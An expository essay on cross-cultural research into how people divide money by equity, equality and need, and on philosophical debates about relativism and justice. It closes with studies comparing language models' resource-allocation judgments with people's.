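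People may also care how the need arose. If Ben gambled away his rent money, Ana could accept that he needs 80 dollars and still deny that she should provide it. Osotua partners face a similar problem, because someone who can count on help has less reason to look after his herd. The Maasai expect partners to act responsibly, which may limit the damage. The experiments mostly don't test whether blame matters. Kittel's players did nothing to cause their thresholds, and students don't choose to be born in a poor country. In the Swiss salary survey, Gilgen and Zangger used poor health, having two children or not having a partner to indicate need. Respondents could see some of these as misfortunes and others as choices.

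Survey respondents can also support need without giving up any money. Kittel and colleagues observe that need ranks high among people's stated views about justice, but that few studies test whether people will pay to support it. When people divide their own money, as in any dictator game, their choices mix fairness with self-interest. Impartial spectators would avoid that problem, but the experimenter would need real workers with different needs and might have to tell a stranger about their debts or illnesses. Cappelen and colleagues only simulated this case, so the splits in their table are a model's predictions rather than spectators' actual decisions.

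These difficulties may help explain why the cross-cultural evidence on need is so limited. More than 65,000 people in 60 countries have divided real money between workers who differed in merit or luck, but the closest equivalent for need involved 391 students in four countries. Most of the other comparisons here used hypothetical cases and covered two countries at a time. Huppert's study of children in 13 countries included an imaginary child with a broken leg, but the children were dividing candy, which would not help with the injury.

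## Are the differences caused by culture?

In the 1984 bonus study, Americans divided the bonus by contribution, while Indians divided it by need. Culture, meaning the values that people in a society pick up from one another, could explain the difference. But India was also much poorer than the United States and had different employers, laws and welfare programs. Since researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up in one country or the other, showing that culture is the cause requires measuring people's values and checking that they predict choices better than the other differences between the countries do.

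Researchers have rarely measured culture directly. *Organizational Justice Across Cultures* (Silva and Caetano, 2016) reviewed 74 papers on fairness at work, 60 of them empirical. Only 19 percent of the empirical studies measured cultural values. More than half used nationality as a stand-in for culture, and 47 percent covered just two countries.

### Collectivism or hierarchy?

The most popular cultural explanation is that collectivists prefer equality and individualists prefer equity. It draws on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who in 1980 scored countries on several dimensions of values, including individualism and power distance (how hierarchical a society is). Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, tested this explanation and reached different conclusions.

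The meta-analysis *Hofstede's I-C Dimension as Predictive of Allocative Behaviors* (2000) reported that people in individualistic countries preferred equity to equality or need. A second meta-analysis, *Reward allocation and culture* (Fischer and Smith, 2003), compared preferences for equity and equality across 14 countries. According to Silva and Caetano's summary, people in more hierarchical countries preferred equity more strongly, and collectivism had no significant effect. Researchers usually class India as both collectivist and very hierarchical, so the two meta-analyses suggest opposite predictions about how strongly people there prefer equity.

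The second result doesn't rule out an effect of collectivism. If each country counts as one data point, a correlation across 14 countries has to be above about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. Silva and Caetano also suggest that hierarchy may have masked the effect, because collectivist cultures tend to be more hierarchical. For example, if collectivism lowered support for equity by 10 percentage points and the hierarchy that usually comes with it raised support by 10, collectivist and individualist countries would look the same on average.

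Pooling studies can also mislead if the decider's position differs between them. In the experiment in Los Angeles and Osaka, the decider's position mattered much more than the decider's country. If studies in one country mostly used spectators as deciders and studies in another mostly used workers with a share at stake, a meta-analysis that ignored this could mistake the effect of self-interest for a cultural difference.

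Later studies provide little support for the popular explanation. In *Distributive justice in Northern Mexico and the US*, Fadil, Segrest-Purkiss and colleagues (2004) gave participants from both places 16 vignettes about dividing money, some with ingroup and some with outgroup recipients. The Mexicans and Americans differed significantly on only one vignette. Even with no real differences, 16 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have a 56 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. The researchers concluded that the two cultures had converged, but a comparison at one point in time can't show that they used to differ.

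There is also evidence that people in collectivist countries like pay that depends on results. The meta-analysis *A cognitive evaluation and equity-based perspective of pay for performance* found a correlation of 0.44 between performance pay and perceived fairness across 13 samples from collectivist countries. It had only one sample from an individualistic country, so it provides very little basis for comparing the two kinds of country.

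Values may still matter for individuals. Adamovic (2022) noted that earlier research had failed to confirm the popular explanation, then studied employees in 28 countries and found that their personal values were related to the rule they preferred. A country's label could be a poor guide to its people's choices because it doesn't reliably reflect their values.

### Which countries are collectivist?

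*Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002) combined 83 studies that compared Americans (and some Canadians) with other groups. On the whole, European Americans were more individualistic and less collectivistic than the other groups. But they were no less collectivistic than Japanese or Koreans, and no more individualistic than African Americans or Latinos. Among the Asian groups, only the Chinese differed greatly from European Americans on both measures.

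If Japanese, Korean and American participants are about equally collectivistic, the popular explanation predicts no difference between them, so the 1988 reward study that found none isn't evidence against it. The best-known studies that did find a difference compared Americans with Chinese participants, so the cause could be something distinctive about China other than collectivism.

Oyserman and colleagues' results show that researchers can't assume Japan and the United States differ in collectivism, but they don't prove that the two countries are equally collectivistic. The team had to rely mostly on comparisons between two groups of students, and on questionnaires in which people may rate themselves against their neighbors.

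When collectivism doesn't explain a result, researchers can try another cultural dimension. The 1990 study found that Koreans followed equality more closely than Japanese and Americans did. One explanation was that Japan and the United States are both "masculine" cultures in Hofstede's sense, meaning they emphasize achievement. This may be right, but with three countries and several dimensions to choose from, it is easy to find a dimension that fits after seeing the results.

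### Economic policy

People may also learn what is fair from the economy they live in. Goudarzi, Badaan and Knowles (2022) tested this with data from more than 160 countries between 1995 and 2019 in *Neoliberalism and the Ideological Construction of Equity Beliefs*. They scored how neoliberal each country's policies were, meaning low taxes, little welfare spending and light regulation of hiring and pay. They measured beliefs with a World Values Survey question that asks people to place themselves on a scale from "Incomes should be made more equal" (1) to "We need larger income differences as incentives for individual effort" (10).

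The researchers wanted to know whether policy changes beliefs or beliefs change policy, so they looked at which came first. If B is a country's average belief, P is its policy score, and t − 1 is the previous survey wave, their model is roughly

B(t) = constant + b × B(t − 1) + c × P(t − 1)

P(t) = constant + d × P(t − 1) + e × B(t − 1)

with further adjustments for income inequality and human development. The estimate of c was 0.24, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.11 to 0.40. So if a country's policy score was one point above its usual level, its average answer was about a quarter of a point closer to the "larger income differences" end in the next wave, roughly four years later. The estimate of e was −0.06, and its interval included zero, so there was no sign that beliefs changed policy over the same period.

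Because the model compares each country with its own average, lasting differences such as religion or geography can't easily explain the result. When the researchers added a measure of individualism (the percentage of people who thought children should learn independence), c fell only to 0.18, and individualism had no clear effect on beliefs. Goudarzi and colleagues point out that this question measures self-reliance. A more competitive kind of individualism, which values status and winning, might be more closely related to equity.

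This is the best evidence that institutions matter, but it has several weaknesses. The survey question mixes fairness with incentives, so someone who thinks large pay gaps are unfair but make people work harder could still answer 10. The question is also about a whole country's incomes, which people may judge differently from Ana and Ben's 120 dollars. The policy index covers more than 160 countries, but each wave of the World Values Survey covers far fewer, so much of the data on beliefs is missing. Something else that changed over time, such as a new government's speeches about hard work, could have affected both policy and beliefs.

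### Markets, income and luck

China's move from a planned economy to markets lets researchers study market exposure within one country. *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior* cites research in which Chinese participants who had lived longer under the planned economy offered more money in dictator and ultimatum games. (In an ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, which leaves both with nothing.) But people who lived longer under the planned economy are usually older, so age might explain the larger offers. The same paper cites a meta-analysis of 37 papers on the ultimatum game that found no significant effect of a country's individualism on offers or refusals.

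National income could affect how people weigh need. Morris and Leung report a suggestion that Indians go by need because visible scarcity there makes protecting people's welfare the most pressing goal. *How Do Organizations Allocate Rewards?* by Fischer, Smith and colleagues (2007) provides some support for this. It covered organizations in Germany, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, the United States and Brazil. Employers relied more on need where unemployment was higher, but also where people put more value on tradition and group ties. With only five countries, these two factors are hard to separate. How much employers relied on equality depended only on characteristics of the organization, with no detectable effect of national values or the economy.

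Income probably doesn't explain all the differences, though. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, found that a country's individualism still predicted results in experiments such as the dictator game after they controlled for economic development. But these experiments measure things like generosity and honesty, which can vary without any change in what people think is a fair division.

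Beliefs about luck might also explain some of the differences. Someone who thinks people control their own fate has more reason to want pay to depend on performance. In *To Accept One's Fate or Be Its Master*, North American adults preferred performance pay more strongly than Japanese adults or Germans did. This fits the idea but doesn't test it well, because the groups differ in many other ways. In the 60-country experiment, people's beliefs about why the rich were rich did not correlate with how they divided the money.

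### Changing the situation

The people in the 1984 study considered how to divide a pay cut as well as a bonus. According to Silva and Caetano, both Americans and Indians favored the needy employee over the deserving one when dividing the cut. If the researchers had asked only about cuts, they might have concluded that the two cultures follow the same rule.

Chinese participants also respond to the setting. They were generous to friends in Leung and Bond's experiments, but Morris and Leung describe a 1995 study in which mainland Chinese participants divided rewards in an organization according to equity. The setting may have drawn attention to productivity, and the recipients were not in the participants' ingroup.

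What people are dividing may also matter. *Cross-cultural differences in the evaluation of distributive justice principles* asked 608 Canadian and German students about pay at work and praise at university. It predicted that people would consider equity fairer for whatever their culture valued more. Canadians did consider equity fairer for pay than Germans did. Both countries are usually considered individualist, so the popular explanation doesn't predict this gap.

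### What the questions measure

Many of these studies used students, who may not resemble other people in their country. In the study of performance pay, German students preferred it more strongly than Japanese students did, but the gap among adults was small and not statistically significant. *Organizational reward allocation* (2004) tried to replicate in actual organizations what laboratory studies had found among British and German students. As expected, equity was more important in Britain than in Germany, but so was need, contrary to the laboratory studies.

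Translation can create differences too. Suppose people in two countries rate the statement "Pay should depend on performance" from 1 to 7. A simple model of their answers is

answer = t + k × belief + noise

Here t is how readily people agree with this wording, and k is how strongly their answers depend on what they believe. Researchers can compare the countries' averages only if t and k are the same in both, a condition psychologists call measurement equivalence. If the translated statement sounds slightly harsher and this lowers t by half a point, the second country will seem to value performance less even if people there believe the same thing.

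Silva and Caetano found only one study in their review that checked for equivalence. In it, Ronald Fischer and colleagues (2011) gave workers in 13 countries a questionnaire about fairness at work. Its four-part structure held up well in all 13 countries, but its scores were less reliable in collectivistic ones, meaning that they contained more noise. Noise weakens correlations. If the true correlation between perceived fairness and loyalty is 0.5, and loyalty is measured without error, the observed correlation will be 0.47 when the fairness scale has a reliability of 0.9, but 0.39 when its reliability is 0.6. A researcher could therefore conclude that fairness matters less to collectivists when only the quality of the measurement differs.

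Single words can also cause trouble. In English, "luck" can mean a random event, such as winning a coin toss, or a lasting quality of a person. The German word *Glück* can mean luck or happiness. Translators may also have to choose between a word that suggests pure chance and one that suggests fate or a blessing. If a respondent hears that the winner was blessed, she may think the winner should keep the money, and the researcher will record her as accepting inequality from luck. Describing the coin toss itself reduces this problem.

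Finally, a national average can hide large differences between groups. The British and German study found such differences between private and public organizations. The comparison with Mexico studied people from the north of the country, which has many export factories, so the results may not apply to farmers in the south.

### Averages and individuals

Even a real cultural difference may reveal little about any one person. Suppose researchers ask people in two countries how much of the 120 dollars Ana should get. The average is 74 dollars in country A and 70 in country B. In both countries, the answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 dollars, so about two thirds of people are within 10 dollars of their country's average.

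With 1,000 people from each country, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.45 dollars, and the difference would be highly statistically significant. But the two distributions overlap almost completely. The table shows what this overlap means for individuals, and how that would change if the gap were 10 dollars.

| | Gap of $4 | Gap of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random person from A gives Ana more than a random person from B | 61% | 76% |
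| Chance of correctly guessing a person's country from their answer | 58% | 69% |
| Share of all variation that lies between the countries | 4% | 20% |

When the gap is 4 dollars, knowing someone's answer lets you guess their country correctly only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even with the 10-dollar gap, the person from B would give Ana more in about one pair out of four. Someone who advised a visitor from B based on the national average would often be wrong about what that visitor thinks is fair.

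### Four reasons to recommend different splits

Suppose Dana recommends giving Ana 80 dollars and Ben 40, and Emil recommends 60 each. They could come from different cultures with different rules, but there are other possibilities:

| They disagree about | Dana's view (80 / 40) | Emil's view (60 / 60) | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Pay should follow the work | Partners should share equally | See whether they still disagree after settling everything below |
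| The facts | Ana did two thirds of the work | Ana and Ben did half each | Show them the same record of the work |
| The relationship | Ana and Ben are colleagues | Ana and Ben are friends | Tell them how Ana and Ben know each other |
| The question | What has each person earned? | What would avoid a quarrel? | Ask a more exact question |

It can be hard to tell whether people disagree about the rule or the facts. Silva and Caetano report that people in collectivistic, hierarchical societies are more likely to count length of service or personal connections as contributions, while people elsewhere may count only performance. Suppose Ben has ten years' experience, and Emil thinks this makes up for Ben doing less of the work. If Emil means that Ben's experience brought in customers, he and Dana disagree about a fact, and the sales records could settle it. If he means that ten years of service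 deserve a reward whether or not they brought in customers, he and Dana disagree about the rule, and more information won't help.

Fadil, Williams and colleagues (2005) go further and argue that equality in collectivistic cultures is a form of equity in which different things count as inputs and rewards. On this view, Emil might say that Ben contributed as much as Ana because he kept the group together. We could test this by asking Emil about a case in which Ben did less work and also caused arguments. If Emil still recommends 60/60, he believes in equality rather than equity.

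The 60-country experiment removed most of the disagreement about facts and relationships, but large differences remained, so people in different countries probably do disagree about the rule to some extent. But the experiment couldn't fully control how people understood the question. A spectator in China who left the money alone may have thought they were being asked whether to interfere, while a Norwegian thought they were being asked what was fair.

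Most everyday questions leave much more unspecified. Suppose 100 people read only that Ana and Ben earned 120 dollars and that Ana says she did more of the work, and 40 of them recommend an equal split. Twenty of the 40 switch to 80/40 when told that Ana and Ben are business partners. Another 12 switch when they learn that records confirm Ana did two thirds of the work, and 3 more switch when asked specifically what is fair. Only the remaining 5 disagree with the majority about the rule. Missing details can also hide disagreement. Suppose Dana and Emil both recommend 60/60, Dana because she assumes equal work and Emil because he believes in equal shares. They will seem to agree until someone shows them the records.

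## Does the fact that norms vary show which norm is right?

Suppose Dana and Emil agree about the facts, the relationship and the question, and Dana still recommends 80/40 while Emil recommends 60/60. If they come from different societies, it is tempting to say that each is right at home. Here is the argument behind that thought:

1. Societies hold different allocation norms.
2. No neutral standard shows that one of these norms is better than another.
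3. So each norm is right in the society that holds it.
4. So an adviser should apply the local norm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised 2026) treats claims like these as separate positions. Social scientists can test whether norms differ. The view that a norm is right wherever people hold it is called "metaethical relativism", and it is a claim about what makes moral judgments true. What an adviser should do is a practical question, and someone could accept relativism and still reject the advice.

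### One principle, two local rules

People can divide money differently while following the same principle. Suppose everyone agrees to cover essential costs first and divide whatever remains by work. Ana and Ben have 120 dollars to share and 100 dollars of essential costs, so they divide only the remaining 20 dollars by work. If they lived in a country where the government paid for rent, food and medicine, they would divide all 120 dollars by work.

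| Who pays for essentials | Set aside for costs | Divided by work | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | $100 | $20 | $33 | $87 |
| The government | $0 | $120 | $80 | $40 |

If people in two countries choose different splits, but each group would choose the other's split under the other country's arrangements, they don't disagree about the principle. A researcher who saw only the splits would probably conclude, wrongly, that people in one country believe in need and people in the other believe in equity.

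Relativists accept that some disagreements disappear this way, but they say others don't, such as whether it is right to sacrifice one innocent person for the sake of a hundred (Wong, 1998, *Descriptive relativism*). The best evidence of a deeper disagreement about allocation is the 60-country experiment, in which spectators judged the same kind of case and still disagreed about lucky gains.

The political philosopher David Miller argued in *Justice for Earthlings* (2013) that culture hardly affects people's general principles of justice, though it does affect how they see their relationships. The results of the later 60-country experiment are hard to reconcile with so small an effect on principles, unless many spectators misunderstood what they were asked to do.

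### Does acceptance make a norm right?

Objectivists, who think moral judgments are true or false for everyone, expect most disagreements to end once people correct their mistakes and set aside self-interest. Relativists think some disagreements are faultless, meaning neither side has made a mistake. Both views are hard to prove. Philosophers also disagree about relativism itself, so a relativist who argues from persistent disagreement has to explain why the same argument doesn't count against relativism.

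Even if relativists are right that no neutral standard ranks 80/40 above 60/60, it doesn't follow that each split is right where people favor it. There might be no truth about which split is right, or there might be one that nobody can discover. Relativists need a further argument that a society's acceptance of a norm gives that norm authority over its members.

The view that majority acceptance makes a norm right has strange implications for dissenters. An egalitarian in a mostly meritocratic country such as Canada would be wrong just because she is outnumbered, and she would become right if enough of her neighbors changed their minds.

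A relativist could instead appeal to what reasonable, well-informed members of the society would accept. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why only members should count, rather than all reasonable people. Relativists could also appeal to an agreement among the members. But if a few powerful people dictated the terms, the others may have agreed only because they had little choice. It is also unclear which society counts, since Ana might belong to both a church that teaches sharing by need and a profession that pays by results.

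Still, what people accept is relevant to what is just. Miller argues that a theory meant to guide people has to connect with what they already believe. He also thinks surveys can correct philosophers' biases. In American data he cites, 80 percent of philosophers called themselves liberal, compared with 18 percent of the public. On this view, popular opinion is fallible evidence about justice.

### What the money means

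The political theorist Michael Walzer offers a better reason to rely on local understandings. In his 1983 book *Spheres of Justice*, he argued that people can't divide a good justly until they know what it means to those who create and use it. As Scanlon explains in *Local Justice*, Walzer treats these "social meanings" as the only relevant standard for judging whether a society distributes its goods justly. So a society can have different rules for different goods. Walzer thought Americans understand medicine as something to distribute by need, and honors as something people must deserve.

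Walzer would ask what the 120 dollars means to people where Ana and Ben live. If they are business partners and people there see business income as a return on work, 80/40 is just. If they are siblings and people see the money as belonging to the household, 30/90 may be just. In a society where siblings keep what they earn, 80/40 could be just for siblings too.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked this theory in The New York Review of Books in April 1983. He argued that people debate justice because they don't share an understanding of it. The American government pays for some medical care for the old and the poor, but the rich buy better care for themselves. Americans could conclude that care should be left to the market and the public programs are a mistake, that it should be distributed by need and the inequality is a mistake, or that justice requires the mixture. Dworkin wrote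 that "justice is our critic not our mirror", and he wanted a theory that could criticize a society's practices.

In a letter to The New York Review of Books that July, Walzer replied that people can interpret a shared tradition well or badly. He compared this to Dworkin's own account of hard cases, in which an ideal judge decides by finding the principles beneath the existing law. Social critics do something similar when they point out that a society claims to give offices to the talented but sells them to the rich.

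Dworkin answered that his judge sometimes finds several interpretations that fit the law about equally well, and then chooses the one closest to abstract justice. Walzer can't use this method, because he denies that such a standard exists outside a society's own understandings. I think Dworkin's objection is a good one when a society is deeply divided, as Americans are about medicine. Walzer's method works better when people break a rule they accept.

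Walzer also came to accept that some criticism has to apply across cultures. In *Achieving Global and Local Justice* (Dissent), he wrote that a critique of extreme global poverty cannot accept that cultural differences matter.

### Siblings or business partners?

Miller argues in *Principles of Social Justice* that the right rule depends on the relationship between the people involved. Need belongs in close communities such as families. Desert, which at work is similar to equity, belongs in associations that people join for their own ends, such as businesses. Equality belongs among citizens. On this view, if Ana and Ben are siblings, they should split the money 30/90. If they are business partners, they should split it 80/40. If the money is a public payment they are entitled to as citizens, they should get 60 each.

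Miller's view resembles Deutsch's hypothesis, but it is about what people *ought* to choose, while Deutsch predicted what they would choose. Miller isn't a relativist, because on this view a society that treated siblings as business partners could be mistaken.

But Ana and Ben could be siblings who run a business together. Miller has argued that principles won't usually clash once people specify the context properly. Buckley, in *Justice in context* (2012), objects that people may then just argue about the context. Ben can call this a family matter and Ana can call it business, and both descriptions are accurate. They could know all the same facts and still disagree about which relationship matters more. Miller accepts that a theory of justice won't always give a definite answer.

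It is also unclear whether siblings who divide money by need are being just or generous. Miller describes a small 1983 experiment by Lamm and Schwinger in which people divided resources between two recipients with different needs. When asked to be just, people gave need less weight if the recipients were close friends, but more if they were acquaintances. Perhaps Ana owes Ben 40 dollars as a business partner and gives him another 50 because she loves him.

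### Agreement between people with different beliefs

The political philosopher John Rawls thought people in a free society would go on disagreeing about religion and morality, so he wanted political principles they could all endorse anyway. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he described an overlapping consensus, in which people with opposing doctrines affirm the same political conception of justice. For example, Ana might support public health care because her religion requires charity, while Ben supports it because he thinks citizens owe each other security. Such a consensus is more stable than a truce based on self-interest, which might end as soon as one side gained power.

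Rawls tried to work out which principles are fair by imagining people choosing them behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. He argued that they would allow inequalities of income and wealth only if these helped the worst-off group. This principle applies to a society's basic institutions, such as its tax system, and not to how Ana and Ben should split 120 dollars, whether they are siblings or business partners. They can follow different norms in private while supporting the same laws.

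Rawls also explains why people who are certain about morality might hold back from imposing it. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he wrote that "the zeal to embody the whole truth in politics" is incompatible with democratic citizenship as he understood it.

### Should an adviser apply the local norm?

Even if relativism is true, it doesn't imply that advisers should follow local norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of relativism. Agent relativists judge people by those people's own standards, whereas appraiser relativists use the standards of whoever is judging. Appraiser relativism is the more common view. If Emil held it, he could visit Dana's country and still recommend 60/60.

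The rule "respect local norms" has a similar problem. If moral rules are right only where people accept them, then an adviser would have no duty to follow this rule in a society that rejects it.

Wong tried to connect relativism and tolerance through the principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them. If some moral disagreements have no rational solution, we will often be unable to give that justification. But this argument for tolerance depends largely on the principle, which a universalist could accept too. Advice is also different from interference, since Ana and Ben can ignore it.

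Universalists, who think some principles of justice hold everywhere, can have good reasons to follow a local norm. If Ana worked extra hours because everyone understood that pay would follow work, switching to 60/60 afterwards would betray the understanding she relied on. A universalist may also know too little about another society to judge it well. Erin Kelly, in *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics* (2018), argues that standards of justice should connect with local values and that misjudging justice in a foreign society can do people real harm.

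### When daughters inherit less than sons

Imagine a society in which sons inherit twice as much as daughters. A father dies and leaves $120,000 to his daughter Ana and his son Ben, so Ana gets $40,000 and Ben gets $80,000.

Suppose first that Ben must spend 40,000 dollars supporting their mother, while Ana has no such duty. Each then has 40,000 left, so even someone who believes in equality everywhere could accept the rule. But if Ben doesn't spend the money on their mother, or Ana ends up caring for her unpaid, equality no longer supports giving him twice as much.

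Now suppose Ben has no extra duties, and people simply believe that family property belongs with sons. A relativist who thinks acceptance makes a norm right would have to say that Ana has no valid complaint. But on Dworkin's view, a tradition can't justify itself, so the rule could be unjust even if everyone, including Ana, accepted it.

Walzer's theory is closer to the relativist's, because unequal shares could be just if they reflect what family property means in that society. *Society against societies* describes the view that people can't criticize another culture because the two cultures lack the shared meanings that criticism needs, and discusses Walzer as its leading modern defender. But Ana could still criticize the rule from within. Perhaps people there also believe that parents owe every child a start in life. Or perhaps men imposed the rule, in which case the meaning of family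 property may not be as widely shared as they claim.

Miller would have more reason to object to sons inheriting more. If need is the right principle within families, being a son doesn't justify a larger share. Miller also discusses dress codes that keep women out of jobs, and asks whether the group that has them should debate them, since cultures are always changing. People could ask the same about inheritance rules.

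For Rawls, it matters whether daughters inherit less because of a law or because of a father's private choice. People behind the veil of ignorance wouldn't know whether they were sons or daughters, so they would have little reason to accept a law that gave daughters less. A father's will is a harder case, because Rawls resisted applying his principles directly to life inside families. Feminist critics objected that this leaves too much injustice unaddressed.

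Wong defends a position between relativism and universalism. He thinks more than one morality can be true, but every true morality must promote cooperation and allow individuals to flourish. On this view, 80/40, 60/60 and 30/90 could all be acceptable ways to divide Ana and Ben's earnings, while the inheritance rule would be wrong if it left daughters without a real chance at a good life. I find this more plausible than the view that every local norm is right or the view that only one split can be, but the exact limits are hard to define.

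Even if most daughters say the rule is fair, their approval may be weak evidence that it is, because people who have had few opportunities may learn to expect less. Philosophers call these lowered expectations adaptive preferences. But it would be patronizing to assume that every woman who supports the rule has been misled. A woman's view should count for more if she knows how other societies handle inheritance and could object without losing her family's support.

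### Fair principles for AI

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, applies Rawls's approach to AI. He argues that designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into their systems. Even if designers found the true theory, they couldn't convince everyone of it by evidence and argument, so building it in would impose their values on people who reasonably disagree.

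Gabriel considers three ways to find them. One is to look for principles that people around the world already share, such as human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. The third is to combine people's views, for example by voting.

He doesn't think designers can simply adopt each society's own principles, since a harmful or oppressive practice may be popular. AI may also be too global a technology for each society to have a version that follows its own rules.

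Human rights could help with the worst cases, but they won't settle most questions about fair shares. They might give Ben a claim to medicine, though not necessarily against Ana. If his basic needs are secure, human rights are compatible with both 80/40 and 60/60. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found broad support for more general principles such as fairness, but people who agree that AI should be "fair" may still disagree about whether fairness covers who benefits from it. These documents also underrepresented Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia.

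Gabriel's approach starts from the idea that people are free and equal, so it isn't neutral between all norms. Someone who thinks sons matter more than daughters could reject that starting point. But any method of seeking agreement has to decide whose agreement counts, and leaving out the daughters is much harder to justify than including them.

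## How do language models divide resources when asked?

People already ask language models to divide resources. To study how the models do this, researchers have mostly given them problems that people had already answered, to compare the models' answers with people's.

### Equal satisfaction or no envy

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B for the fairest allocation in ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire, posing each problem to each model 100 times. In each problem, a few people want several indivisible goods, and three of the problems also include some money.

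They judged the answers by three main standards of fairness:

- An allocation is *equitable* if the gap between the most and least satisfied person is as small as possible. Despite the name, this has nothing to do with equity in the sense of rewarding contribution.
- It is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's share.
- It is *maximin* if the least satisfied person is as satisfied as possible, an idea that comes from Rawls.

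Hosseini and Khanna give an example with three goods and two people, here called Ana and Ben. Ana values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana / Ben | Standard it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 / 35 | Equitable |
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45 / 40 | Envy-free |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 / 65 | Maximin |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 / 40 | Highest total value |

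The equitable allocation leaves good 2 unassigned and makes Ana envy Ben, since she would rather have good 1. Ana and Ben would both be better off with the envy-free allocation, but then Ana would be slightly more satisfied than Ben.

People often choose equal satisfaction even when it leaves someone envious. In one of the ten problems, three people can each get one good, which they value at 45, 40 and 45, and there are 5 units of money to hand out. Giving all the money to the second person leaves everyone with 45, but the third person envies the first, whose good she values at 50. Giving the third person the money instead removes the envy and leaves the three with 45, 40 and 50. About 55 percent of people chose the equal outcome and 13 percent the envy-free one. GPT-4o chose the equal outcome in 8 of 100 answers, Gemini in 2, and the other two models in none. In a problem without money,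 33 percent of people chose the perfectly equal outcome, while GPT-4o chose it in 1 of 100 answers and the other models never did.

The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna let the models pick from a menu of allocations that people had favored. GPT-4o now chose the equal outcome more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it.

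GPT-4o and Claude therefore seem to have had trouble finding the equal outcome, rather than a preference against it. Their explanations often described giving goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which rarely leads to equal satisfaction, and many contained errors. Even when told to care about minimizing inequality, GPT-4o succeeded only about 17 percent of the time. Asking one of these models to propose a split could produce a very different result from asking it to choose between splits.

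### Stricter than people

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than those four, including GPT-5.6-Terra, on a different task. Each model played one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure and judged its own share. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who had judged the same shares.

When asked whether their share was acceptable, people said yes 73 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 30 percent. When asked instead whether they wanted to swap with another pirate, people kept their share 31 percent of the time and the model 26 percent, a much smaller gap.

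The most capable models almost always accepted envy-free shares and almost never accepted shares that met only a weaker standard, such as one where adding a single item would bring the share up to a quarter of the total value. People accepted these weaker shares about half the time. The models' strictness is a drawback because an envy-free allocation often doesn't exist. If Ana and Ben inherit one painting that both want, whoever goes without it will envy the other. A model negotiating for Ana might turn down a compromise that she would have accepted.

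Newer models haven't become steadily more like people, either. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matched person 61 percent of the time, while Phi-4, a much smaller and older model, did so 67 percent of the time. The task didn't require the models to propose a split, though, so it can't show whether newer models are better at finding the equal outcomes that GPT-4o missed.

### Who gets the kidney?

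*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. The models agreed with people less about dependents. Most people favored the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favored the patient with fewer.

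The researchers also compared how models and 289 people ranked eight types of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People tended to give more weight to age than to drinking, but many models did the reverse. People also made trade-offs, and might choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer, whereas two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

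The models' choices also varied much less than people's. In a set of 14 cases, 17 percent of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of the models' choices, depending on the model. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in most cases, but the models rarely did.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a later study, found nearly the opposite in 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The task was to allocate a kidney between two patients who were identical except that one had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs. That patient had since stopped, and the doctor expected both to do equally well after a transplant. About 68 percent of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history, whereas the models chose to decide randomly 83 percent of the time.

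On average, the models and people both rated the patient's responsibility for the habit at 4.4 out of 5. But the models rated deciding on that basis as more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. This makes the models' random choices look more like a form of equality than indecision, because a lottery gives both patients the same chance at a kidney that can't be split.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to its patients, who differed in ways that many people consider legitimate grounds for a choice, such as age. That can't be the whole explanation, because models in the earlier study also favored the lighter drinker when nothing else differed. Those models may have treated heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant was more likely to fail, which the later study ruled out. The newer models may also have different preferences, since only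 Llama 3.3 appears in both studies.

Random choices fell from 83 to 64 percent when the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation instead of after a series of similar ones.

### Blame and money

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. For example, one person asking for rent had lost a job because of weak sales, while another had lost one by missing shifts because of drinking. The models gave more to people whose need had an outside cause than to those whose own choices had led to it, as people generally do.

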